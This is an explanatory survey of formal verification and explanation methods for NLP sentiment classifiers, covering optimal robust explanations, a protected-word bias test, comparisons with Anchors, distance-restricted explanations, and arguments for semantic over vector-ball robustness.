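The part-of-speech filter checks grammar but not meaning, so it lets "bad" replace "good" because both are adjectives. Some of the flips in the upper-bound statistics may therefore be correct behaviour counted as weakness. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that similarity of meaning between phrases is crucial and requires a method that accounts for context. They left this and networks that use attention to future work.

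## 2021: explanations with a proof that the chosen words suffice

The safe radius ranks words one at a time, so it does not show whether the top three together would be enough to determine a classifier's output. An explanation of why a classifier called a review negative needs a set of words that is enough. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, set out to find such words and prove that they suffice. Four of the five authors, including Kwiatkowska, worked at Oxford. The group had used verifiers in 2020 to measure a distance, but here they used them to answer the same yes-or-no question about many different sets of words.

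### What counts as an explanation

Each word w in a text t gets a perturbation set B(w), which contains the vectors that may replace w's own. Now choose a subset E of the words. Hold the words in E fixed and let all the others take any vector from their sets, in any combination. The inputs that result form the set B_E(t). The subset E is a robust explanation if the classifier M gives every one of them the original label:

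M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t).

Several subsets may pass this test, so the user gives each word a positive cost. An optimal robust explanation is a robust explanation with the lowest total cost. If every word has a cost of 1, it is one with the fewest words.

An optimal explanation always exists, because fixing every word leaves nothing that could change the label. The empty set is a robust explanation if the label stays the same under permitted changes to all the words at once, which is what an ordinary robustness certificate guarantees. Adding words to a robust explanation keeps it robust, since it only removes variants from B_E(t). The length of the shortest explanation is therefore the smallest number of words that must be fixed to certify the label. A classifier that is robust to every permitted change has the empty set as its optimal explanation for every text, even though it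 must have some basis for its labels.

The answer also depends on the perturbation sets. La Malfa and colleagues used two kinds, an epsilon-ball around the word's vector and the smallest box containing the vectors of the word's k nearest neighbours in the embedding. The Stanford certificate of 2019 also used such boxes, but built them from substitutes found in a counter-fitted embedding. The Oxford neighbours come from an embedding trained on the sentiment task itself, like the Keras vectors of 2020, so a neighbour of "dreadful" is likely to be another negative word, though not necessarily one that could replace it in the sentence.

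The box avoids a weakness of the 2020 balls, most of which probably contained no word except the original. A box around 15 neighbours always contains those 15 words, and users can understand "the 15 nearest words" more easily than "a distance of 0.05". The box still contains infinitely many vectors that correspond to no word.

### Why the changes need a limit

The idea of a sufficient subset came from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, encoded a classifier as a set of logical constraints and looked for a smallest set of input values that, together with those constraints, implies the prediction. Abduction is reasoning from an observation (here, the prediction) back to a hypothesis that would account for it (here, the set of input values). An abductive explanation must guarantee the prediction for any values of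 the remaining inputs, however far from the original ones.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a small example of the problem. A classifier reads three real numbers and returns class 1 if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. Otherwise it returns class 0. The input (1, 1, 1) is in class 1. If only x₂ may change, setting it to 4 makes x₂ + x₃ equal 5 and flips the class. Changing only x₃ to 4 also flips the class, as does changing only x₁ to 0. All three numbers have to stay fixed, so the explanation is the whole input.

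If the changes must now add up to at most 1, x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 3 when x₁ is fixed at 1. This is below 4, so the class does not change. The explanation shrinks to x₁ alone, which is the number that matters most near this input.

The problem is worse for texts because they have many more coordinates. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", whose shortest robust explanation is the entire review even with balls of radius 0.1 around its words. If the changes were unlimited, the explanation for most texts would be the whole text, which is useless, so the group bounded them. The resulting explanations are less general because they hold only for replacements inside the perturbation sets.

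### Three words with a margin of 3

Suppose a classifier takes three words as input and its margin for the predicted label is 3. Changing a word within its perturbation set can lower the margin by up to 4 for the first word, 1 for the second and 1.5 for the third, and these losses add together.

If all three words may change, the margin can fall to 3 − 6.5 = −3.5, so the empty set is not an explanation. Fixing only the first word keeps the margin at or above 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so that word alone is a robust explanation. Fixing only the other two words lets the margin fall to 3 − 4 = −1, so every robust explanation must contain the first word. With equal costs, the first word alone is therefore the optimal robust explanation.

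Three words have only eight subsets, so one can check them by hand. A 25-word text has more than 33 million, and each check is an NP-complete verification problem. La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing search methods so that only a few subsets need checking.

### Searching with hitting sets

When a verifier rejects a candidate explanation, it returns a counterexample, an altered input with a different label. Every robust explanation must contain at least one of the altered words, because otherwise the counterexample would leave the whole explanation unchanged and still change the label. Every robust explanation therefore shares at least one word with each set of altered words found so far, which makes it a hitting set for those sets.

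The algorithm uses this fact in a loop.

1. Find the cheapest set of words that hits every counterexample in the collection. At the start there are none, so this is the empty set.
2. Ask the verifier whether the label holds when only these words are fixed.
3. If it does, stop. If not, add the new counterexample to the collection and repeat.

The search ends when the lowest-cost hitting set passes the check. This set is an optimal explanation because every robust explanation must include at least one word from each set in the collection, so none can have a lower cost.

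In the three-word example, suppose the verifier always returns a counterexample in which every free word has changed. The empty set fails, so the algorithm adds {1, 2, 3} to the collection. Any single word hits that set. If the algorithm tries word 2, the check fails because words 1 and 3 are free, and it adds {1, 3}. If it then tries word 3, that fails too, and it adds {1, 2}. Word 1 is now the only single word that hits all three sets, and the fourth check confirms that it suffices.

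Counterexamples that change many words are easy to hit, so they rule out few candidates. The Oxford group found that the plain method often failed to finish on their classifiers, particularly with large perturbation sets, so they added a search for sparse attacks, which flip the label by changing as few words as possible. The search picks random subsets of words of a given size and moves their vectors in the direction that most damages the prediction. When an attack succeeds, the search keeps it and tries again with one word fewer, until it finds no attack or runs out of attempts.

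In the example, a sparse attack would find that changing word 1 alone flips the label. The collection would then contain {1}, the next candidate would have to be word 1, and the second check would end the search. In practice, sparse attacks cut the time for the tweet-length text "insanely hilarious!" from 88 seconds to 9, with ε = 0.05. Searches on three other texts, which had exceeded the two-hour limit without sparse attacks, finished in 79, 159 and 1,521 seconds.

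### Searching for the words that can go free

The other method instead looks for the set of words with the greatest total weight that can all vary at once without changing the label. The remaining words are the optimal explanation. Logicians call the free words a maximum universal subset and the fixed words a minimum satisfying assignment, which is the lowest-weight choice of values that makes a formula true whatever values the other variables take. In 2012, Dillig, Dillig, McMillan and Aiken published an algorithm for finding such an assignment.

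The search starts with every word fixed and frees one word at a time, using the verifier after each step to check whether the label still holds. At each word it tries both freeing the word and keeping it fixed, and it abandons a branch that cannot beat the best set found so far. In the example, the check fails when word 1 is freed, so word 1 stays fixed. The check succeeds when word 2 is freed, and again when word 3 is freed with it. The remaining branch keeps word 2 fixed and could free at most word 3, which is fewer than the two words already freed, so the search drops it. After three checks it returns word 1 as the explanation.

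In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every word. La Malfa and colleagues tried the highest-cost words first. After freeing a word, they used extra checks to remove candidates that could no longer be free alongside it.

Neither method was faster on every text. On "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the search for free words took 0.44 seconds, and the method using hitting sets with sparse attacks took 10.49. On another text, the search for free words took 931 seconds and the other method took 159. Both methods find only one optimal explanation, though a text may have several. To list them all, the group tested every subset of the same cost. There are at most 120 such subsets for an explanation of seven words out of ten, but more than two million for five words out of 50.

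### The two verifiers

Both searches need a complete verifier to prove that an explanation is optimal. If a verifier returns "unknown", the search can safely treat the result as a failure and keep the word in question fixed. The final set of words still suffices, but it may include unnecessary ones, so it is no longer provably optimal. The incomplete verifiers that the group had used in 2020 were therefore unsuitable.

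La Malfa and colleagues used Marabou and Neurify. Marabou, by Katz, Barrett and others who had built Reluplex, turns a question about a network into a system of constraints and either finds an input that satisfies it or proves that there is none. Neurify, which Wang and others published in 2018, propagates symbolic intervals. Like the linear bounds of 2020, these track how each value depends on the inputs.

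Marabou was fast on fully connected ReLU networks but used too much memory on convolutional ones. Neurify handled convolutional networks better but accepted only square two-dimensional grids as input, which is an awkward format for text.

### What the group could compute

The experiments used sentiment classifiers for Treebank texts, tweets and IMDB reviews. From each collection, the group chose 40 texts, half positive and half negative, and deliberately included strongly worded ones and hard cases such as double negations. The chosen Treebank texts and tweets had 10 to 50 words, and the IMDB reviews had 25 to 100. The sample is small and hand-picked, so its percentages are not estimates for the full collections.

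The networks had three to six layers and 1,300 to 18,000 parameters. They were 69% to 81% accurate on IMDB and 82% to 89% accurate on the Treebank. Each word was represented by a vector of five numbers, which the group found to be the best compromise between accuracy and what it could prove. This fits the 2020 results, where certified radii were largest in five dimensions.

The paper gives the following figures for epsilon-balls, with times in seconds:

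| ε | Words in the explanation | Search for free words | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8 ± 8 | 64 ± 64 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176 ± 176 | 340 ± 335 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,540 ± 2,539 | 3,563 ± 3,536 |

At ε = 0.1, the mean times are about 42 minutes for the search for free words and 59 minutes for hitting sets, with spreads almost as large as the means. These figures look more like the midpoint and half-width of a range than a mean and a standard deviation. If they are, the longest explanation in each row has exactly ten words, which is the input length of the networks in the paper's printed epsilon-ball examples. If an explanation length of 5 ± 5 were instead a mean and a standard deviation, half of the explanations would have to be empty and the other half would have to have ten words. Read as ranges, the figures for ε = 0.1 would mean that the search for free words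 took between 0.6 seconds and 85 minutes, and hitting sets took between 28 seconds and 118 minutes, just inside the two-hour limit. The explanations would have covered between five and all ten of the words.

Neither method could handle some epsilon-balls, so for most of its results the group used boxes around nearest neighbours, which were faster to verify. The largest network it solved took 100 words of an IMDB review as input.

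La Malfa and colleagues describe the explanations as compact and consistent with the predicted sentiment, especially for the more accurate classifiers. Less accurate ones gave explanations with seemingly irrelevant words such as "film" and "and". They based this judgement on the printed examples, and did not ask readers to rate the explanations or measure whether people found them useful. One example shows how the method can help with debugging. A classifier labelled "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and its explanation contained "not" and "dreadful". The authors infer that the network took both as negative words and missed that "not" reverses "dreadful".

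### The test for bias

The same method can show whether a decision depends on words that should not affect it, such as a director's name in a film review. La Malfa and colleagues call these words protected, and they define a decision as biased if some permitted change to the protected words alone flips the label. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word.

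The test gives each protected word a cost higher than that of all the unprotected words together, so the search avoids protected words where possible. If the lowest-cost explanation still contains a protected word, then every explanation must contain at least one.

Suppose the first word in the three-word example is a director's name. If the name is allowed to change, the margin can fall to −1 even when the other two words stay the same. No robust explanation exists without the name, so the decision counts as biased.

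The proof also shows that one call to the verifier, with every word fixed except the protected ones, can determine whether the decision is biased without a search. If any explanation without protected words is robust, the set of all unprotected words is robust too, because adding words preserves robustness. The full search also finds the other words on which the label depends.

In one example, a network that reads ten words classified "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". With ε = 0.05, the optimal explanation consisted of the seven words "Whether", "or", "are", "enlightened", "by", "any" and "Derrida". Every robust explanation included the philosopher's name. Two other cases involved the names in reviews of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* and *Frida*.

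Whether these decisions are biased in the usual sense depends on which words may replace a name. The perturbation set for the *Frida* review was a box around the 375 nearest words, and in a sentiment embedding the words nearest to a name may not be names. A classifier that treated all directors identically would fail the test if the box around one director's name contained a strongly negative adjective. This failure would not be evidence of prejudice against a person, because the classifier should react to that adjective.

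The authors note that one can build a box around any group of words, so a user could choose a better set of replacements, such as other directors' names. If swapping one name for another lowered the margin by at most 1 in the three-word example, the margin would stay at 2 or more and the decision would pass the check.

### Anchors, and whether the comparison is fair

Anchors, a 2018 follow-up to LIME by the same researchers, also explains a label by a set of words that should suffice for it. It estimates sufficiency by sampling texts that keep those words and replace the others with a language model's suggestions. An anchor's precision is the probability that the label stays the same under these replacements. The method searches for anchors that have high precision and apply to many texts.

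La Malfa and colleagues extracted anchors for their classifiers and ran the verifier on each, using a box around the 15 nearest words for fully connected networks and the 25 nearest for convolutional networks.

| Network and texts | Average precision | Anchors proven robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Treebank | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, Treebank | 0.995 | 0% |
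| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

With 40 texts per collection, 12.5% is five anchors and 7.5% is three. The last figure matches two out of 37, so three texts may have dropped out.

An anchor can have high precision and still fail verification. Suppose that in the three-word example only one in 200 replacements for the first word lowers the score by the full 4, and the rest leave it unchanged. An anchor of the third word alone then has a precision of 0.995 but is not robust. The verifier searches for the bad replacement, while sampling estimates how rare it is. Whether its existence or its rarity matters more depends on whether someone is trying to find it.

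The authors argue that the comparison favours Anchors, because their own boxes are small compared with the range of texts that the language model can generate. This is true if one counts words but not if one counts vectors, because the language model generates real words, while nearly every point in a box corresponds to no word. The verifier may have rejected many anchors because of points that match no text, and the paper does not report how many counterexamples lie near an actual text. Testing combinations of the 15 or 25 real neighbours would have partly answered this, since any combination that changed the prediction would be a counterexample made of real words.

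Real words alone might have provided counterexamples to most anchors, though. If an anchor fixes one word of a 25-word text and each of the others has 15 neighbours, there are about 1.7 × 10²⁸ possible texts. Even if only four in a thousand changed the label, there would be some 7 × 10²⁵ counterexamples. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that proving there are none is a much stronger requirement than Anchors was meant to meet. They propose keeping the anchor and adding the fewest words that make it robust, which their method finds by searching only among sets of words that include the anchor.

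*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) clarifies the dispute by distinguishing three kinds of sufficient set. A baseline sufficient set keeps the label the same when a fixed filler replaces all the other words. A probabilistic set does so with at least a stated probability when the replacements come from a stated distribution, and Anchors is designed to find sets of this kind. A robust set does so for every replacement in a stated region, as the Oxford explanations do.

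Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors on classifiers built on BERT, without a verifier. On IMDB, 89.1% of its explanations kept the label when the other words were replaced with random words, but only 39.6% did when they were replaced with BERT's blank symbol. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 35.2% and 40.2%. So the choice of replacements can drastically change how often Anchors' explanations keep the label, even in tests that don't require a proof.

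They raise another objection, which also applies to the Oxford method. Holding some words fixed and changing the rest produces inputs unlike any the classifier saw in training. Its behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary sentences, so a word can enter an explanation merely because the classifier reacts erratically to nonsensical text.

A second group has since checked Anchors with a verifier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and a similar method, SIS, were provably sufficient. Bassan and colleagues found that 97.5% of the anchors for a handwritten-digit classifier withstood a gradient attack. The figures are not directly comparable because the settings differ, and a gradient attack can miss counterexamples that a verifier would find.

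### Distance limits become standard

La Malfa and colleagues had to limit the changes because they were working with text. In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva made the limit part of the general theory. Their distance-restricted abductive explanation is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same class for every point within distance ε of the original. Removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee.

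The algorithm computes an explanation in a single pass through the input's features. It starts with every feature fixed, then frees them one at a time, each time using a verifier to check whether a nearby input with a different class now exists. If one does, the algorithm fixes that feature again. Otherwise, it leaves the feature free. An input with m features needs m queries, and any verifier will work if it can hold chosen features fixed and always reaches a correct answer. If the verifier runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature fixed, so the explanation still suffices but may be longer than necessary.

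Earlier methods for exact explanations had handled networks with about 20 ReLU units. Huang and Marques-Silva used Marabou to explain decisions of the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex work. These networks have only five inputs, however, so each explanation took five queries.

The single pass takes less computation than the Oxford searches because it looks for a minimal explanation, while they look for a minimum one. *FAME* (2026), a later paper on formal explanations for neural networks, defines a minimal explanation as one that cannot lose any member, and a minimum explanation as the smallest of the minimal ones. The difference in size can be large. Suppose a text has a margin of 3.1 and four words that can reduce it by 2.5, 1, 1 and 1. If the pass releases the word with the largest effect first, it can release none of the others, and the explanation has three words.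 If it releases the other three first, the explanation has only the word with the largest effect.

The distinction between minimal and smallest explanations is also why two statements about difficulty seem to conflict. The overview *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) states that computing a distance-restricted explanation is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the number of features. That is true of minimal explanations. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest robust explanation for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. It requires finding a set of words and then showing that no allowed change to the others alters the prediction. They also prove that approximating the smallest size to within a factor of nearly the square root of the number of inputs is just as hard in the worst case. The long and uneven running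 times of the Oxford searches are consistent with these results, although worst-case results do not predict the time for any particular text.

Work since then has mostly made explanations faster to compute or added new types. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory further and gives more efficient implementations. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) extends the approach to contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of inputs whose change can flip the class, and tests it on images of digits and traffic signs. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set for all the contrastive ones, and vice versa. The Oxford loop relies on this relationship, since each of its counterexamples identifies a set of words that can flip the label.

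### Transformers remain out of reach

These methods call a verifier many times, so they can explain only networks that a verifier can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on the field's annual contest, describes a benchmark with two small image transformers whose proposers had to cut layers and attention heads sharply and replace one type of normalisation with another to make verification feasible. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which gives minimal and sufficient explanations of image classifiers in terms of concepts, leaves transformers to future work.

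Bassan and colleagues avoided the verifier by training a network to produce its own explanations. Along with its label, the network outputs a score for each input word, and the words that score above a threshold form the explanation. Training runs each text through the network a second time with the other words replaced, and penalises the network if the label changes or the explanation is long. For BERT on IMDB, 98% of explanations kept the label when the blank symbol replaced the other words, and 96% did with random replacements. They took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 22 seconds for Anchors, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But they covered 29% of the text with blanks and about half with random words, whereas anchors covered about 1%. The rates at which explanations kept the label were measured on test texts, so no individual explanation comes with a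 proof.

Two papers from 2026 prove properties of transformers' internal workings rather than which words suffice. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers statements about attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on the others. For example, it can prove that the words with the most attention stay the same throughout a bounded neighbourhood of the input. The method uses the fact that attention weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. The paper reports that verifying the output of BERT-tiny, a miniature version of BERT, took 0.7 seconds per text. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a small circuit extracted from a transformer makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on a specified set of inputs. Making such claims checkable required building or modifying models, and the paper does not claim to verify arbitrary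 language models end to end.

*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) also uses the definition of a sufficient set to test small language models. The model must find a minimal sufficient set of features for a decision made by a hidden rule. It has 30 turns, in which it can query how the rule decides other cases or whether a proposed set suffices. An exact program that has every correct answer then grades the result. Here the language model explains the rule, which is simple enough to check completely.

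La Malfa returned to explanations with Michael Wooldridge and two other co-authors in *Fixed Point Explainability* (La Malfa, Vadillo and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a formal notion of fixed point explanations. A fixed point of a procedure is something that the procedure returns unchanged, so the explanation should stay the same when one applies the explainer to it again. This requires consistency, but does not by itself guarantee that the label stays the same when the other words change.

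## 2021 to 2022: the case against copying image robustness into language

The Oxford group's radii and explanations both depend on a region drawn around a text's vectors. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), two members of the group, asked whether robustness inside such a region is worth having. In *The King is Naked*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, they argue that language researchers had adopted as their standard a definition made for images, although it covers only a narrow part of what happens in language. The work they criticize includes the group's own research on the maximal safe radius.

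### Robust to vectors, robust to words

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska start with two existing definitions. A classifier f is locally continuously robust at an embedded text x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

This is the property that the certified radii of 2020 establish. Local discrete robustness imposes the same condition on fewer points, namely those in the ball that consist entirely of real word vectors:

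f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in E(V)^l ∩ Ball_ε(x).

Here V is the vocabulary, E is the embedding and l is the number of words, so E(V)^l contains every text of that length.

Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because every real text in the ball is also a point in the ball. The converse is false. For example, the word at (0.6, 0.4) with margin 2a − b has two substitutes, at L-infinity distances of 0.05 and 0.3, and both keep the label. With ε = 0.3 the classifier is therefore discretely robust. It is not continuously robust, because the ball also contains the point (0.3, 0.7), which flips the label although no word lies there.

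A region that curved around the misclassified vectors could keep the harmless text further out, but such shapes are too expensive to compute with.

Both definitions also leave out most ways of rephrasing a sentence, because they only consider replacing words. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" should also label "the film was nice" correctly, but that robustness doesn't guarantee the right label for "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion in three words instead of four. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska connect this to Zipf's law, the observation that a few words make up most of any text while a very large number of others each occur rarely. Unusual phrasings are common taken together, so they matter even though each one is rare.

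The other objection is that replacing a word with its neighbour in an embedding may change the correct label, as when the embedding puts "good" beside "bad". If a ball around "good" contains "bad", proving that the classifier's label stays the same across the ball also proves that it misclassifies one of the two sentences. Training a network to make such proofs possible could teach it to ignore the difference between the words.

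### An oracle and a linguistic rule

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's alternative begins with an oracle, an idealised judge that always gives the right answer on texts that belong to a task and rejects all others. For film reviews, the oracle labels "the movie was good" positive and "the movie was not good" negative, and it rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto, which an ordinary classifier would label positive or negative.

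A linguistic rule takes a text and a task and produces a set of new texts, all of which the oracle accepts. It may add, remove or replace words. The rule for shallow negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". It doesn't produce nested negations such as "it is false that the movie wasn't good".

Let p be the classifier's performance on the task, on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, and let τ be a small tolerance. The rule R turns the text s into a set of texts S′, and p′ is the performance on those. The classifier is τ-semantically robust for R and s if

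E[p′] ≥ p − τ,

where E is the average over S′. It is semantically robust for the rule and the whole task if this holds for every text in a test set.

The new definition differs from the older ones in two ways. First, the correct label may differ between the original and the variant, so a classifier passes by calling "the movie was not good" negative. The older definitions would count that change of label as a failure if the sentence fell inside the ball. Second, the new definition checks the classifier's labels against the correct ones. The older definitions check only that the label stays the same, so a classifier that labels every text positive is perfectly robust under them.

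La Malfa and Kwiatkowska present discrete robustness as a special case of their notion, in which the rule replaces words with their neighbours in the embedding. The match is only approximate, because their notion uses an average, which tolerates some failures unless p = 1 and τ = 0, and counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones. They also prove that continuous robustness is not a special case, because rules produce texts and almost no vector in a ball corresponds to a text.

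### Ninety per cent on the test set, forty on negation

They trained four kinds of small network: fully connected, convolutional, LSTM and self-attention. Each network had three layers and about 40,000 parameters, and took 25 words as input, each represented by a 50-dimensional vector. They trained 20 of each kind on SST-2, the version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with only positive and negative labels. Each kind's average test accuracy was between 0.896 and 0.910.

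The group then tested the networks on negation, on reviews that mix praise and criticism but have a clear overall verdict, and on sarcasm. They generated the sentences from templates with fixed labels, filling the gaps with words from lists. One sarcastic template yields "Please throw this very long comedy movie into the ocean, and thank me later". The table gives average accuracy before and after extra training on sentences with the phenomenon being tested.

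| Phenomenon | Training | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Negation | Augmented | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mixed sentiment | Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Mixed sentiment | Augmented | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Sarcasm | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Sarcasm | Augmented | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

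The ordinary networks did no better on these sentences than random guessing, which scores about 0.5 with two labels. Two of them did worse than that on negation. A network that ignored "not" would get nearly every simple negation wrong, so a score of 0.40 suggests erratic behaviour or a bias towards one label more than it suggests a single consistent mistake.

The extra training sentences came from a collection of difficult cases that Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal published in 2019. Since the test used templates, any improvement had to carry over from one kind of sentence to another. LSTMs improved on negation and mixed sentiment, and self-attention networks on negation and sarcasm. The fully connected and convolutional networks gained almost nothing, and the LSTMs became worse at sarcasm.

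The gains also depended on how many times the group repeated the new sentences, which were few compared with the roughly 112,000 in SST-2. Repeating them 500 times had no effect, 750 times helped the LSTMs and self-attention networks, and 1,000 times or more made every network worse. Because the setting worked only in this narrow range, it may not work as well elsewhere.

### BERT, and a second set of test sentences

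After fine-tuning, BERT reached 0.90 on SST-2, the same as the small networks. On the templates it scored 0.79 for negation, 0.70 for mixed sentiment and 0.85 for sarcasm. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that test accuracy is a poor guide to linguistic ability, since models with the same accuracy differ so much on the templates. They suspect that BERT's advantage comes from its pre-training on large amounts of text. A very deep LSTM without pre-training also reached 0.90 on SST-2 but scored only 0.58 on negation. When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska built classifiers on fewer of BERT's layers, accuracy on SST-2 fell, but performance on mixed sentiment and sarcasm showed no consistent trend with depth. They fine-tuned BERT only once because of the computation required, so its scores have no measure of spread.

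They also tested the models on the sentences from Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, and took BERT's results there as support for the template method. The evidence is more mixed when BERT is compared with the fully connected networks, the simplest design.

| Phenomenon | BERT, templates | Fully connected, templates | BERT, collected sentences | Fully connected, collected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
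| Negation | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Mixed sentiment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sarcasm | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

BERT is far ahead on negation in both tests. On the collected sentences, it does worse than a 40,000-parameter network on mixed sentiment and equally well on sarcasm. Much of its lead on mixed sentiment and sarcasm may therefore come from the templates.

Some template labels are debatable. One negation template produces "This comedy movie is not extremely boring", labelled positive, although many readers would read this as faint praise at best. Both sarcastic templates printed in the paper are labelled negative. If most of the others are too, a classifier biased towards negative answers would score well without recognising sarcasm.

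### What certified training did and did not change

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested whether networks that are robust in the older sense handle linguistic rules better. They used interval bound propagation to train 20 fully connected and 20 convolutional networks, with L-infinity radii of 0.001 and 0.01. These networks performed comparably to ordinarily trained ones or worse.

Some results improved and others worsened. The fully connected networks' scores fell from 0.47 to 0.29 and 0.28 at the two radii on mixed-sentiment templates, but rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72 and 0.71, on the collected sentences with mixed sentiment. The convolutional networks improved on negation templates, from 0.38 to 0.50 and 0.47, and the paper marks both gains as statistically significant. On sarcasm, the convolutional networks trained with the smaller radius averaged 0.64 with a standard deviation of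 0.40, so some must have been right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as one would expect if nearly all the test sentences have the same label.

The radii limit what this comparison can establish. The larger one, 0.01, is 0.3% of the embedding's diameter of about 3.17. If the diameter is a straight-line distance, even the corner of the box, where all 50 coordinates have moved by 0.01, is only 0.07 from the original word, or about 2% of the diameter. In the 2020 experiments, the replacements that flipped a label were on average 5% to 6% of the diameter away. The embeddings differ, so the comparison is rough, but boxes of this size probably contained no word except the original. If so, the training never required the networks to treat two different words alike, and it's no surprise that it did little for negation.

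A more informative experiment would train networks against boxes that contain real synonyms, as Jia and colleagues did, and then test them on the linguistic rules. Such training would probably not teach a network to handle negation, and the 2019 work never claimed that it would. But the experiment could test whether robust training does the harm that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska predict. They argue that it treats every embedding dimension as equally important, and so blurs distinctions that a classifier needs. In their own tests, average accuracy fell as the training radius grew.

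Training 30 networks for semantic robustness with extra negation sentences raised their accuracy on unseen negations from 0.49 to 0.55 but also lowered their accuracy on SST-2 from 0.904 to 0.884.

### An average is not a proof

Under semantic robustness, a classifier that scores p = 0.90 with a tolerance of 0.05 may get 15% of a rule's sentences wrong and still count as robust. A certificate would exclude all of those errors, and someone trying to fool the classifier would look for those sentences. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska write that semantic robustness provides "stronger guarantees" for complex linguistic phenomena, but their evidence is average accuracy on samples, which proves nothing about a sentence outside the sample.

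A proof would be easy to get for templates. A template with three gaps and ten words for each gap has 1,000 versions, and a small network can label them all in moments. The paper could then have reported how many templates the network labels correctly in every version, which would be a true certificate, though only for the listed sentences. It reports averages instead.

The oracle is harder to supply, because a program that always gave the right answer would make the network unnecessary. In the experiments, the authors act as the oracle by labelling each template. For richer variants, they suggest that a language model write the sentences and people check them. This is close to behavioural testing, which uses small sets of examples to test each ability a model should have. A team that included the makers of LIME had proposed such tests in 2020 under the name CheckList.

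The criticism of the older definitions doesn't depend on the experiments, though. It follows from the definitions that a ball around a four-word text contains no three-word text, and that a constant label is the wrong goal when replacing a word with one of its neighbours reverses the meaning.

### Grammar that breaks when words change

A year later, *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2022) studied the vectors inside language models rather than the answers of classifiers. BERT and its relative RoBERTa give each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence, and researchers had found that they could recover much of a sentence's grammar from these vectors. They trained a probe, a small network, to predict one grammatical fact from the vectors while the language model stayed fixed. La Malfa and colleagues asked whether a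 probe still works when a few words are replaced but the sentence structure stays the same.

They used four probes. One predicts each word's part of speech. The other three predict the syntax tree's root, its depth, and the distance between any two words in it. The tree links each word to the word it depends on.

To change a sentence, the authors replaced a limited number of words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They generated several versions and kept the one that changed the most words while changing the tree least, according to an automatic parser. For each sentence, they tried several replacements and recorded the largest drop in the probe's performance, then averaged these drops over all sentences. Like the 2020 tree search, this method can find failures but can't prove there are none.

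The tests covered six collections of English sentences. With at most two words changed, accuracy in finding the root fell by between 0.44 and 0.61, depending on the model and the layer. The share of tree links that the probe recovered fell by between 0.11 and 0.28. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that BERT and RoBERTa are as brittle as GloVe and Word2Vec, two older embeddings that give a word the same vector in every sentence. This is fair for the syntax trees, but for parts of speech BERT and RoBERTa lost fewer correctly tagged words (between 3.1 and 4.1) than the older embeddings (about 6.5 and 6.8).

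The altered sentences stayed close to the originals in vector space, with average cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. For RoBERTa's last layer the similarity was 0.98, yet the probe's accuracy at finding the root fell by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a small distance between two representations doesn't ensure that a probe will recover the same grammar from both, which adds to the case against measuring robustness by distance alone.

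Part of the drop may come from the replacements. One printed example changes "Drs. Ali work wonders" to "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", which removes the verb. When a replacement changes a sentence's structure, a probe that correctly recovers the new structure counts as wrong, because the authors score it against the old tree. On average, the trees barely changed when the authors parsed the altered sentences. But the procedure keeps the most damaging version of each sentence, so odd replacements probably count for more in the results than in that average.

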